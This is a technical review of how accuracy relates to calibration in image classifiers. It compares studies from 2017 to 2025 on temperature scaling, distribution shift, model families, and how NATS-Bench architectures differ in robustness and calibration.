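Wald and colleagues tested the idea beyond the theorem's assumptions. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour helps predict the label in the training domains, but the relationship reverses in the test domain. They trained 300 models with three methods and compared each model's average ECE across the training domains, measured on held-out examples, with its accuracy in the test domain. The linear correlation was −0.92, so better calibration across the training domains was strongly associated with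 higher accuracy in the test domain.

Wald and colleagues also trained tumour classifiers on tissue images with a penalty for miscalibration in each training domain. Average accuracy on images from an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8%. The size of that gain is uncertain because the four runs without the penalty had a standard deviation of 14.4 points. They treat the theorem, which assumes a linear model and unlimited data, as motivation for the method and not as a full justification.

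### A shared bound under distribution shift

Oh and colleagues, who trained CLIP with CaRot, derived an upper bound that covers calibration and classification error on shifted data together. For a two-class predictor *h*, let ε(*h*) be the average squared difference between its output and that of a calibrated predictor. The calibration half of the bound is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shifted}}(h) \le \hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{original}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{a sampling term}.$$

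The first term on the right is the calibration error on a sample of the original data. In the second, *d* is the number of features and σ_min is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after each feature has been rescaled to variance 1. σ_min is small when some features are nearly redundant. Δ is the lowest combined error that any predictor in the family achieves on the original and shifted data. The sampling term shrinks as the original sample grows.

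The other half of the bound has the same right-hand side, but its left-hand side is the squared prediction error on the shifted data, plus a measure of how sharp the calibrated predictions are, minus 1. This half therefore does not limit classification error by itself.

The derivation assumes that the inputs may change between the two datasets while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Each feature on its own must have the same distribution in both datasets, and every pair of features must be jointly Gaussian. The predictor must be a sum of functions of single features. The proof also assumes that calibration error is always larger on the shifted data than on the original.

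Even when all this holds, every predictor satisfies the bound, however bad it is. The left-hand side can never exceed 1, while *d*/σ_min is at least *d*, the number of features, because rescaled features have a smallest singular value of at most 1. Oh and colleagues concede that the bound "seems quite loose" and rely on experiments for support. A tighter shared bound still would not make the two errors rise and fall together, since each could lie anywhere below it.

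Oh and colleagues based a training method, CaRot, on the bound. It discourages redundant features and trains the network to match the softer predictions of a running average of its own earlier versions, which is meant to improve calibration. Compared with FLYP, the fine-tuning method it builds on, CaRot raised average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 59.4% to 62.6% and lowered ECE from 0.184 to 0.079. Discouraging redundancy without the softer targets gave 59.5% and 0.180, so nearly all of the improvement appeared only with the softer targets.

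In the same experiments, fine-tuning a larger version of CLIP with FLYP slightly raised its average accuracy on the shifted sets, from 70.9% to 71.4%, but worsened its calibration, doubling the average ECE from 0.071 to 0.147.

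## Accuracy and calibration in published image classifiers

In theory, a network can be both accurate and well calibrated, but four comparisons of image classifiers, published between 2017 and 2025, disagree on whether more accurate networks are better calibrated in practice. In the 2017 comparison, the more accurate networks were less well calibrated. In the 2021 comparison, the newest and most accurate families were among the best calibrated. The 2023 comparison covered 523 models and found almost no overall relationship between accuracy and calibration. In the 2025 comparison, the more accurate models again looked less well calibrated.

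### The networks of 2017

The idea that accuracy costs calibration comes largely from Guo and colleagues. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016. They trained both on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images and tested them on 10,000 others. LeNet classified 55% of the test images correctly, and its average confidence was close to that. The ResNet classified 72% correctly but was far too confident, with an ECE of 16.53% compared with LeNet's 4.85%.

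Guo and colleagues based their conclusion that networks had changed on a 2005 finding by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities. That finding concerned two-class problems, and LeNet was the only older network that Guo and colleagues tested on images.

LeNet and the ResNet differ in almost everything, so comparing them supports only the weakest claim of a trade-off, that accuracy and miscalibration happened to go together. To look for causes, Guo and colleagues trained more networks on CIFAR-100 and varied one feature at a time. Deeper ResNets tended to make fewer errors but had a much higher ECE. So did wider ones, which have more filters (small pattern detectors) in each layer. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers to make training easier, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated,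 whatever the learning rate. Weight decay improved calibration even at strengths that reduced accuracy, but the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much of it as those of earlier years.

These experiments bear on the stronger claim that a particular change in training raises accuracy and harms calibration. Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality. Their explanation was that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and can then keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident. That confidence carries over to new images, where the network is still often wrong.

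Guo and colleagues saw signs of this in the ResNet whose log-loss got worse while its test error was still falling. Both measures dropped as soon as they cut the learning rate, after 250 passes through the training data, and diverged only afterwards. The temperature needed to correct the network's confidence rose throughout training. They concluded that the network gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

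Their own measurements after temperature scaling weaken that conclusion. These are the results for the five networks they trained on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after scaling | Log-loss | Log-loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 55.1% | 4.85% | 2.02% | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Wide ResNet | 72.0% | 15.00% | 2.32% | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-110 | 72.2% | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.50 | 1.04 |
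| DenseNet | 73.6% | 10.37% | 1.18% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 75.1% | 12.67% | 0.96% | 1.12 | 0.86 |

Stochastic depth means skipping random layers during training. Before scaling, LeNet has by far the lowest ECE. After scaling, three of the four newer networks have a lower ECE than LeNet, and on CIFAR-10 all four do. The remaining differences are small, and a perfectly calibrated network whose confidences were spread evenly over the 15 bins would have an ECE of about 1.2% by chance on 10,000 images. The scaled figures therefore don't establish that the newer networks were better calibrated, but they give no sign that higher accuracy left them worse calibrated after scaling.

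Even before scaling, the newer networks have lower log-loss. The ResNet's is lower than LeNet's, although its ECE is more than three times as high. Scaling barely changes LeNet's log-loss but cuts the ResNet's by almost a third.

The pattern also depends heavily on including LeNet. Among the four newer networks, the two most accurate had the lowest ECE before any scaling.

Calibration also varied with the dataset. A 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet had an error rate of 22.3% and an ECE of 5.48%. The ResNet with stochastic depth had a similar error rate on CIFAR-100, 24.9%, but its ECE was more than twice as high. ImageNet's 1.3 million training images are much harder to memorise than CIFAR-100's 45,000, so the difference is consistent with overconfidence growing once a network has mastered its training set, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

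### Larger models and newer families

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues tested whether the pattern still held. They tested each of 180 models on 79 datasets: ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and the 75 corrupted sets of ImageNet-C. The models came from 16 families, each a group of networks with the same basic design and training method but different sizes. They measured ECE with 100 equal-mass bins and fitted temperatures on 10,000 ImageNet images held out from the test.

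The 2017 pattern did not continue into the next generation. Three of the newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks such as AlexNet, from 2012, or the ImageNet models of Guo and colleagues. These were ViT (vision transformers), MLP-Mixer (another design without the sliding filters of convolutional networks) and BiT (ResNets trained on very large datasets). The newest designs kept their advantage after temperature scaling, so it did not come only from a better average level of confidence.

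Within most families, however, larger models were more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. In one pair of ViTs, the larger model had a lower error rate (11.8%, compared with 19.4%) but a higher ECE (0.017, compared with 0.010). The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, a family trained on social-media images with their hashtags as labels, in which larger models were better on both measures.

Accuracy and calibration error can rise together within each model family but be negatively correlated when the families are pooled. Suppose an older family has three models with accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80% and ECEs of 0.030, 0.035 and 0.040. A newer family has accuracies of 82%, 86% and 90% and ECEs of 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. Within each family, the more accurate model always has the higher ECE, so the rank correlation is 1. Across all six models it is −0.54, because the newer family is better on both measures.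 Choosing a size within one family therefore involves a small trade-off that doesn't arise when choosing between the families.

Minderer and colleagues describe a separate trade-off curve between accuracy and calibration for each model family. Making a BiT model larger moves it along BiT's curve, but no size of BiT reaches the curve for ViT, which is better calibrated at any given accuracy.

The trend within model families is small, and for BiT its direction depends on the number of bins. But chance error makes the larger, more accurate models look better calibrated, so it cannot explain the opposite trend that Minderer and colleagues found with 100 bins.

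They then tested whether more training data explained why the families differ, since the newer models had learned from huge collections of images before training on ImageNet, a step called pretraining. They compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For the smallest model, BiT-R50x1, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, almost unchanged over a more than 200-fold increase in data. For a larger one, BiT-R101x3, it was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236, with no steady trend. Accuracy rose consistently with more data, especially for the larger models.

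Those models also differed in how long they had trained, so Minderer and colleagues then varied the amount of data and the length of pretraining separately. The amount of data had no consistent effect on calibration. Longer pretraining cut BiT-R101x3's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. This is direct evidence for the stronger claim in the case of longer pretraining, although ECE rose by less than 0.01.

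Because size and pretraining could not explain the gaps between families, Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture was a major cause, since the two best-calibrated families were not convolutional. They did not test this by training different architectures in the same way. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) disputes their explanation, because ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was better calibrated on ImageNet than a ViT when both had trained on labelled images. CLIP models had higher ECE than these supervised models on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R, even though they were more accurate on ImageNet-R. The paper suggests that training data and objectives may matter more than architecture.

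#### Choosing between accuracy and calibration

Minderer and colleagues also asked which model a practitioner should choose when one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They imagined a user who can accept a model's answer, risking a large penalty if it is wrong, or refer the case to a person for a fixed penalty. In a comparison of two BiT models, the larger had an error rate 8 percentage points lower but an ECE 0.009 higher. It gave a lower total penalty when the user referred up to 70% of cases. Results were similar for other pairs, including a ViT and a ResNeXt-WSL that differed by about 0.03 in both error rate and ECE.

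This test is weaker evidence about the value of calibration than it appears, because it compares the models at the same referral rate. Each model refers the cases it is least confident about, so only the order of the confidences matters, and halving every confidence would not change a model's result. Calibration would matter to a hospital that refers every case below a confidence of 0.9, because an overconfident model would refer too few.

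#### The effect of size on shifted images

The trend with size reversed on corrupted images. As the corruption became more severe, the larger models in most families had lower ECE than the smaller ones, especially after temperature scaling on clean images. Accuracy and calibration worsened with severity for nearly every family, but calibration declined more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the others. So a small model chosen for its slightly better calibration on clean ImageNet might be the worse calibrated one on badly blurred photographs.

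Accuracy and calibration were also correlated across the shifted datasets. In some model families, error rate and ECE followed a simple power law across models and datasets. Minderer and colleagues note that some correlation is expected, since random noise in a model's outputs raises both errors. Part of it also comes from differences between datasets, because a given model is both less accurate and less well calibrated on severely damaged images. That part does not help in choosing between two models for the same images.

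Models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet kept that position on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

### A wider collection of models

The 2021 study mostly covered model families that had recently set records. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) used a broader sample of 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public libraries, timm and torchvision, and measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins. Across the whole collection, ECE had almost no rank correlation with accuracy or with the number of parameters.

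Within families it ranged from one extreme to the other. The table gives Spearman's correlation between accuracy and ECE for some of the larger groups, so a positive number means that the more accurate models were worse calibrated. (Galil and colleagues report the same figures with the sign reversed.)

| Family | Number of models | Correlation of accuracy with ECE |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT | 28 | −0.89 |
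| NFNet | 13 | −0.78 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | −0.09 |
| ViT | 31 | 0.17 |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.22 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | 0.29 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.90 |
| RegNetY | 12 | 0.98 |

The more accurate of two RegNetY models, which are convolutional networks, was almost always worse calibrated, while the more accurate of two XCiT models, a variant of the vision transformer, was usually better calibrated. The correlation is positive in 20 of the 43 groups that Galil and colleagues list, negative in 22 and zero in one. Across the whole collection it is near zero, even though some groups have strong correlations in opposite directions.

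Not all of these relationships are reliable. Galil and colleagues write that each family tends to have a strong correlation. But the correlations are weak in the largest groups, and many of the strongest come from groups of only four to six models. If accuracy and ECE were unrelated, four models would still have a one in twelve chance of showing a perfect correlation, positive or negative. RegNetY's correlation of 0.98 across 12 models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

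Galil and colleagues' results partly agree with those of Minderer and colleagues. In both studies, larger BiT models were more accurate and worse calibrated, with a correlation of 0.81 among the eight that Galil and colleagues tested. Their four weakly supervised ResNeXts showed the opposite pattern, as the ResNeXt-WSL family did in Minderer and colleagues' 2021 study. But Minderer and colleagues found that calibration worsened as accuracy rose within most of their families, while about half of Galil and colleagues' families did not show this. One reason may be that Galil and colleagues appear to have calculated their correlations from unscaled confidences, so a family's result may reflect how its average confidence changed with size.

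#### Training methods and architecture

The collection also contained pairs of models with the same architecture and training except for one technique, so Galil and colleagues could isolate the effect of each technique. Knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher network, improved ECE more than adversarial training, extra pretraining or learning from weakly labelled images did. It helped even when the teacher was much worse calibrated than the student became. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, improved ECE only slightly, in line with the BiT results.

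Distillation could also change how strongly calibration was related to accuracy within a model family. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.89 among XCiT models trained without distillation, but only −0.09 among the distilled versions.

ViTs from a few training recipes, including the original one, had a lower ECE than every other kind of model of the same size, and the best of them had an ECE of 0.0054. ViTs from other recipes were unremarkable, even when trained on similar amounts of data. Galil and colleagues compared the recipes and could not find the cause. Good and ordinary ViTs shared optimizers, levels of label smoothing and pretraining data. The only setting that separated them was the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update. It was 4,096 in the successful recipes and at most 2,048 in the others, and Galil and colleagues doubted that a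 doubling could explain so large a difference.

This counts against architecture as a sufficient explanation, because the same architecture produced both excellent and ordinary calibration.

#### Calibration and ranking

Galil and colleagues also measured how well each model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance.

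They illustrate the difference with two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Model B is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.4, which is very poor, but its AUROC is 1. An investor who acted only on the predictions with a confidence of 0.6 would never lose money.

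Splitting the Brier score into calibration error and refinement shows the same difference. When the score is computed on whether each answer is right, model A's is 0.0475, all of it refinement, and model B's is 0.16, all of it calibration error. Replacing model B's confidence values of 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 would remove its entire error, but changing model A's single confidence value could not improve its score.

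Among the 523 real models, the correlation between AUROC and ECE was −0.44, so models that ranked their answers better had only a moderate tendency to be better calibrated. In some families, the relationship was reversed. Among undistilled XCiT models, those with higher AUROC usually had worse ECE, with a correlation of 0.76.

Accuracy was also nearly uncorrelated with ranking across the collection (0.03). EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than a small ViT trained with the SAM optimizer. But when the models could decline doubtful images, the ViT could reach 95% accuracy on up to half of the images. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% on any share of them, because too many of its most confident answers were wrong.

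Temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence, even though it never changes a model's answers. For example, a model might give one image's top class a probability of 0.62, with nearly all the rest on one other class, and another image's top class 0.60, with the rest split equally between two classes. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first confidence to 0.73 and the second to 0.82, which reverses their order. Galil and colleagues found that scaling often improved AUROC, mainly in models whose fitted temperature was below 1. It made ECE slightly worse for a few models, which can happen because fitting minimises log-loss rather than ECE.

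### Underconfident models

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) asked in *Beyond Overconfidence* whether newer models had continued the improvement of 2021. They used six trained models from the timm library. Three represented an established generation (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a Swin Transformer), and three represented the then-current one (ConvNeXt-B, BEiT-B/16 and EVA-S/14). BEiT and EVA are transformers that learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers.

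On ImageNet, the three newer models were more accurate but had higher ECE. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. Hekler and colleagues describe this as a growing trade-off that contradicts the 2021 findings. Their main analysis used 15 equal-mass bins, and the result also held with 25 and 50 bins.

The newer models, however, were underconfident, whereas those in 2017 were overconfident. If ConvNeXt's confidence was too low at every level, it averaged about 0.77, compared with an accuracy of 0.86. Temperature scaling corrected most of this, lowering ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT. ConvNeXt, the more accurate model, was then slightly better calibrated than ViT, though it had been much worse before scaling. More flexible corrections, which fit a curve to the confidences, worked even better for all six models.

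Three newer and three older models are too few to show that newer networks in general are worse calibrated before scaling, and Galil and colleagues' ViT results show how much calibration can vary between trained versions of the same design. All three newer models had also been pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, while ViT was the only older one that had. Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data and training recipe, any of which could explain the underconfidence. Label smoothing and mixup, two common training techniques, are known to lower confidence.

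#### Results on shifted photographs

Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. All the models made more errors as the severity increased. ECE rose for the older models, as in earlier studies, but fell for the newer ones.

The newer models' initial underconfidence explains this, because damage to images usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.86 and an average confidence of 0.77 on clean images, a gap of 0.09. On blurred images its accuracy drops to 0.70 and its confidence to 0.68, so the gap shrinks to 0.02. Its average confidence is now about right, but only by coincidence, and it is no better at indicating which predictions are wrong.

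Temperature scaling on clean images removes this accidental advantage. If scaling raised the model's confidence to 0.86 on clean images, its confidence might be about 0.77 on blurred ones, where its accuracy is 0.70. The scaled model would then have a larger calibration error under blur than the unscaled one. Temperature scaling had this effect on EVA, raising its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of damage.

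Minderer and colleagues had already seen the same behaviour in the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, which was underconfident on ImageNet and became better calibrated under corruption. They argued that such models are biased towards a particular level of shift rather than better calibrated in general. After temperature scaling on clean images, the family's ECE rose with corruption severity, as it did for the other families. On this reading, the 2025 results extend an exception in the 2021 study to more models.

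Results were similar on photographs from other sources. On ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet, while the older models' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. On ImageNet-A, whose images are much harder, the older models' calibration got far worse and the newer models' stayed about the same. Temperature scaling still helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but raised its ECE on ImageNet-A. It made EVA's calibration worse even on ImageNet-V2. ResNet and ViT, which were overconfident on both datasets before scaling, became better calibrated on both.

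The newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones after scaling, including under severe shift, so their advantage did not come entirely from two errors happening to cancel out.

#### Results on medical images

The order was different again on four medical datasets, which contained 780 breast ultrasounds, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. Hekler and colleagues took ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on each dataset.

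On all four datasets, the convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. ResNet is the oldest design of the four and ConvNeXt one of the newest, so the age of the design does not explain the result. On ImageNet, by contrast, accuracy and calibration had conflicted before scaling. The breast result is less certain because the test set is only part of the 780 images, and with fewer than 500 examples an ECE estimate can reliably detect only large calibration errors.

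Hekler and colleagues also damaged the skin photographs in 15 ways, some of them typical of clinics, such as black corners or stray lettering. Every model's ECE rose with its error rate, including ConvNeXt's and BEiT's. The ECE of these two architectures had fallen on damaged ImageNet photographs, so Hekler and colleagues attribute that fall to training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar images, rather than to architecture. ConvNeXt still had the highest accuracy and lowest ECE on the damaged skin images.

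### Why the sign changes

The clearest cases of a trade-off, from 2017 and 2025, have the same form:

| Year | Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after scaling | Main error before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | LeNet | 55.1% | 0.049 | 0.020 | slight |
| 2017 | ResNet-110 | 72.2% | 0.165 | 0.013 | overconfident |
| 2025 | ViT-B/16 | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 | overconfident |
| 2025 | ConvNeXt-B | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 | underconfident |

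In each pair, the more accurate network has the higher ECE before temperature scaling and the lower ECE afterwards. Fitting a single number, the temperature, after training therefore removes the apparent loss of calibration in both pairs. The fitted temperature was above 1 for the 2017 network and below 1 for the 2025 network. The pairs come from different datasets, so their ECEs should not be compared across years.

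ECE hides this difference because it ignores the direction of the error. Between 2017 and 2025, the most accurate networks in these studies went from strong overconfidence to a small average calibration error and then to underconfidence. Their confidence fell steadily relative to their accuracy, so ECE fell and then rose. A study will therefore find that progress improved calibration if it compares the first two periods, but harmed it if it compares the last two. Neither result implies that accuracy itself affected calibration.

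In the families that Minderer and colleagues studied, rescaling made a trade-off easier to see rather than removing it. Differences in average confidence had obscured the distinctions between ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT. Once rescaling removed those differences, the small rise in ECE with model size became consistent within most families. This rise is much smaller than the gaps in the table, and it reverses under heavy corruption, so small models are not the better choice for every use.

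The choice of models can change the sign of the correlation between accuracy and calibration, even without rescaling. Accuracy would appear to harm calibration in a sample made up mostly of RegNets and to help it in a sample of XCiTs. The near-zero correlation among 523 models reflects which families the two libraries contained, and in what numbers. Conclusions about broad categories such as CLIP also depend on which models are tested. Minderer and colleagues judged CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, and the best CLIP model tested by Galil and colleagues, with an extra layer trained on ImageNet, had a lower ECE than 96% of the collection. But *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* found CLIP models overconfident and worse calibrated than its supervised models.

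Measurement also adds some variation, particularly after scaling, when models differ little. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* compared nine networks on CIFAR-100 and found that the standard calibration errors were much more sensitive to the choice of bins than the alternatives it proposes. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a test of medical models that work with both images and text, correlated accuracy with ECE across datasets and found that the sign of the correlation depended on the calibration method and the underlying model. With temperature scaling, higher accuracy often went with lower ECE, but with one penalty-based method it consistently went with higher ECE.

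## Two surveys that measured accuracy, robustness and calibration together

Two large surveys measured accuracy, robustness and calibration on the same networks, so we can use them to check whether one property is a good substitute for another. Their results seem to conflict. Tao and colleagues found that, among accurate networks on CIFAR-10, the more robust ones had lower expected calibration error (ECE). Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error among 326 ImageNet models.

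### A catalogue of small networks

Nearly all of Tao and colleagues' networks came from NATS-Bench, a public catalogue for research on neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good network designs. Every network in the catalogue has the same skeleton of repeated modules called cells.

One part of the catalogue, the topology search space, varies the wiring inside the cell. A cell has four nodes joined by six edges, and each edge carries one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that passes the signal on unchanged, or "zero", which removes the edge. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, but only 6,466 are distinct, because skipped and missing edges can make two wirings equivalent. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) explains that such duplicates have the same information flow and differ only for numerical reasons.

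The other part, the size search space, keeps one cell fixed and varies the number of filters at five points in the network. Each point has eight options, from 8 to 64 filters, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 designs.

The two parts together contain 39,234 designs. Tao and colleagues report 117,702 unique architectures, but they count every design three times, once for each dataset it was trained on. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes and images 16 pixels wide.

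The robustness data come from *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) and cover only the 6,466 topology designs. Jung and colleagues ran four attacks on every network: FGSM, PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, and Square Attack, which searches at random without using the network's gradients. They also tested the networks on 15 kinds of image damage at five severity levels, but only for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All their results are raw accuracies.

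None of these networks had trained on attacked or damaged images. Within each dataset, they all used the same training recipe, which altered the images only by random flips and crops. The wiring still made a large difference. Among 408 designs with the same number of parameters, average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 ranged from 21% to 40%.

Because the networks in the survey were all trained with the same recipe, differences in training cannot explain why one architecture is better calibrated than another. The single recipe also means that the survey's correlations may not hold for networks trained in different ways.

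### Accuracy and ECE on CIFAR-10

Among networks with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones had lower ECE. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence against a trade-off. The pattern disappeared when they included all 6,466 designs.

Much of the pattern among the accurate networks may be arithmetic, because an overconfident network's ECE cannot exceed its error rate. Tao and colleagues ran search programs on the catalogue, and one that searched only for accuracy reached 94.0%, with an ECE of 4.25%. The error rate was 6.0%, so the ECE was about 70% of its maximum. Networks with figures like these have an average confidence of about 98%, which can rise little further, so gains in accuracy tend to reduce ECE directly.

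Weak networks are an exception to the pattern because they can also have low ECE. In the extreme case, a cell with every edge removed passes nothing on, and a network whose output doesn't depend on its input can be perfectly calibrated. Less extreme designs may be too weak to fit their training images, which keeps their confidence fairly low.

ECE may therefore rise and then fall as designs improve. Suppose a weak network has an accuracy of 70% and an average confidence of 72%, a middling one has 88% and 95%, and a strong one has 94% and 98%. If all three are overconfident in every confidence bin, their ECEs are 0.02, 0.07 and 0.04. Calibration worsens as accuracy rises from the first network to the second, then improves as accuracy rises again in the third. In the size search space on CIFAR-10, ECE similarly rose over the smallest groups of networks and then fell as the networks grew larger.

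Even among the best networks, the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches with a combined score that gave calibration more weight than accuracy. With one search method, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.6% and ECE improved from 4.25% to 3.91%. A second method produced similar changes, but random search did not improve ECE. Within this catalogue, there is a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but it is very small, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of each.

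### Whether robustness adds anything to accuracy

Tao and colleagues ranked the topology designs by their accuracy on CIFAR-10. They calculated Kendall's correlation between ECE and each robustness measure for the top 1,000, then for larger and larger groups. In the top 1,000, ECE correlated strongly with clean accuracy and with every robustness measure, including accuracy under PGD and Square Attack and accuracy on images with shot noise, snow or glass blur.

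Among the top 4,000 networks, most of these correlations had disappeared, including ECE's correlations with accuracy on clean and snowy images. But accuracy under PGD still correlated highly with ECE. Three other calibration measures agreed with ECE regardless of how many weak networks the group contained.

Other researchers had judged calibration methods by how well a network distinguishes its usual images from unfamiliar ones, such as photographs of house numbers. Tao and colleagues found that this measure, too, stopped tracking ECE in the larger groups, and they advise caution in using it.

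Because all these robustness measures are raw accuracies, their correlation with ECE in the top 1,000 could reflect the correlation between clean accuracy and ECE. This is plausible for corruption, because average accuracy on corrupted images followed clean accuracy fairly closely across Jung and colleagues' designs. When they changed one operation at a time in the most accurate design, every change lowered both accuracies.

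Accuracy under attack was less closely tied to clean accuracy. Some of the same one-step changes raised accuracy under attack while lowering clean accuracy. Jung and colleagues also ran search programs, first for designs with high clean accuracy and then for designs that resisted FGSM. The table gives the best search method's average results on CIFAR-10, alongside the highest value any design in the catalogue reached on each test.

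| Goal of the search | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.7% | 41.2% | 56.9% |
| Resistance to FGSM | 93.9% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| Best in the catalogue | 94.7% | 58.9% | 58.6% |

Searching for clean accuracy found networks whose accuracy was within two points of the best possible on corrupted images, but almost 18 points below the best possible under PGD. In this catalogue, clean accuracy therefore predicts average corruption robustness well but PGD robustness poorly.

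This fits how the correlations changed as Tao and colleagues added weaker networks. Accuracy on snowy images stopped correlating with ECE when clean accuracy did, as it would if it only reflected clean accuracy. Accuracy under PGD still correlated with ECE when clean accuracy no longer did, so it must carry some other information about calibration.

Jung and colleagues found that network designs ranked very differently from one kind of corruption to another, so accuracy on a single kind, such as snow or glass blur, may not follow clean accuracy as closely as the average across corruptions does.

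A partial correlation would be a more direct test. It estimates how strongly robustness *R* and ECE *E* are related once accuracy *A* has been taken into account:

$$\tau_{RE\cdot A} = \frac{\tau_{RE} - \tau_{RA}\,\tau_{EA}}{\sqrt{(1-\tau_{RA}^2)(1-\tau_{EA}^2)}}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that ECE has a correlation of −0.5 with robustness and −0.6 with accuracy. If robustness and accuracy have a correlation of 0.8, the partial correlation between robustness and ECE, controlling for accuracy, is only −0.04, so robustness adds almost nothing to what accuracy already tells us about ECE. If robustness and accuracy have a correlation of 0.2, the partial correlation is −0.48, nearly as strong as the original −0.5. Both teams published their measurements, so anyone could calculate the real figures without training a network.

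Neither team explains why PGD robustness tracks ECE so well. The design of the cell may affect both. The 20 designs with the best combination of accuracy and ECE all had a skip connection on the edge from the cell's input to its output. Jung and colleagues found that a convolution on that edge seemed to make networks easier to attack, while a skip connection did no harm if the cell also had convolutions in sequence. If certain cell designs improve both robustness and calibration, PGD robustness could help rank the designs in this catalogue but not networks that differ in other ways.

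### Changing the dataset

A design that was well calibrated on one dataset was often poorly calibrated on another. Across the topology designs, the ECE ranking on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with the one on CIFAR-100 and none with the one on ImageNet16-120. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 rankings were negatively correlated. The rankings on the two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, correlated better with each other than with the CIFAR-10 ranking.

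The negative correlation could arise if ECE rises and then falls as capacity grows. On CIFAR-10, the best designs may already be so confident that more capacity mainly reduces their errors. On ImageNet16-120, which is harder, more capacity may still raise confidence faster than accuracy. The designs with the most capacity would then have relatively low ECE on CIFAR-10 and relatively high ECE on ImageNet16-120.

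The effect of width fits this account. Tao and colleagues compared networks that had the same number of filters at every point, from 8 up to 64. Width made only a modest difference to ECE on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet16-120 ECE rose from about 3% to 8% as the networks widened. Since the cell and the training recipe stayed the same, this is good evidence that widening these networks harmed their calibration on that dataset. Guo and colleagues also found that wider ResNets were more accurate and worse calibrated.

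ECE is harder to measure on ImageNet16-120, for which Tao and colleagues list only 3,000 test images. With so few, a perfectly calibrated network whose confidences were spread evenly over 15 bins would have a measured ECE of about 2.2% by chance. This noise is too small to explain a rise from 3% to 8%, but it could change the ranking of networks with similar ECEs and so weaken the correlations with other datasets.

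Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison on other kinds of model. They fine-tuned 11 vision transformers on all three datasets, and ECE on ImageNet16-120 again had little correlation with ECE on the other two. Six standard convolutional networks ranked differently in calibration on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even when trained with losses meant to improve it. So did seven CLIP models, which classified the images without further training. These groups are too small to give precise correlations, but the results all suggest that calibration rankings depend on the dataset.

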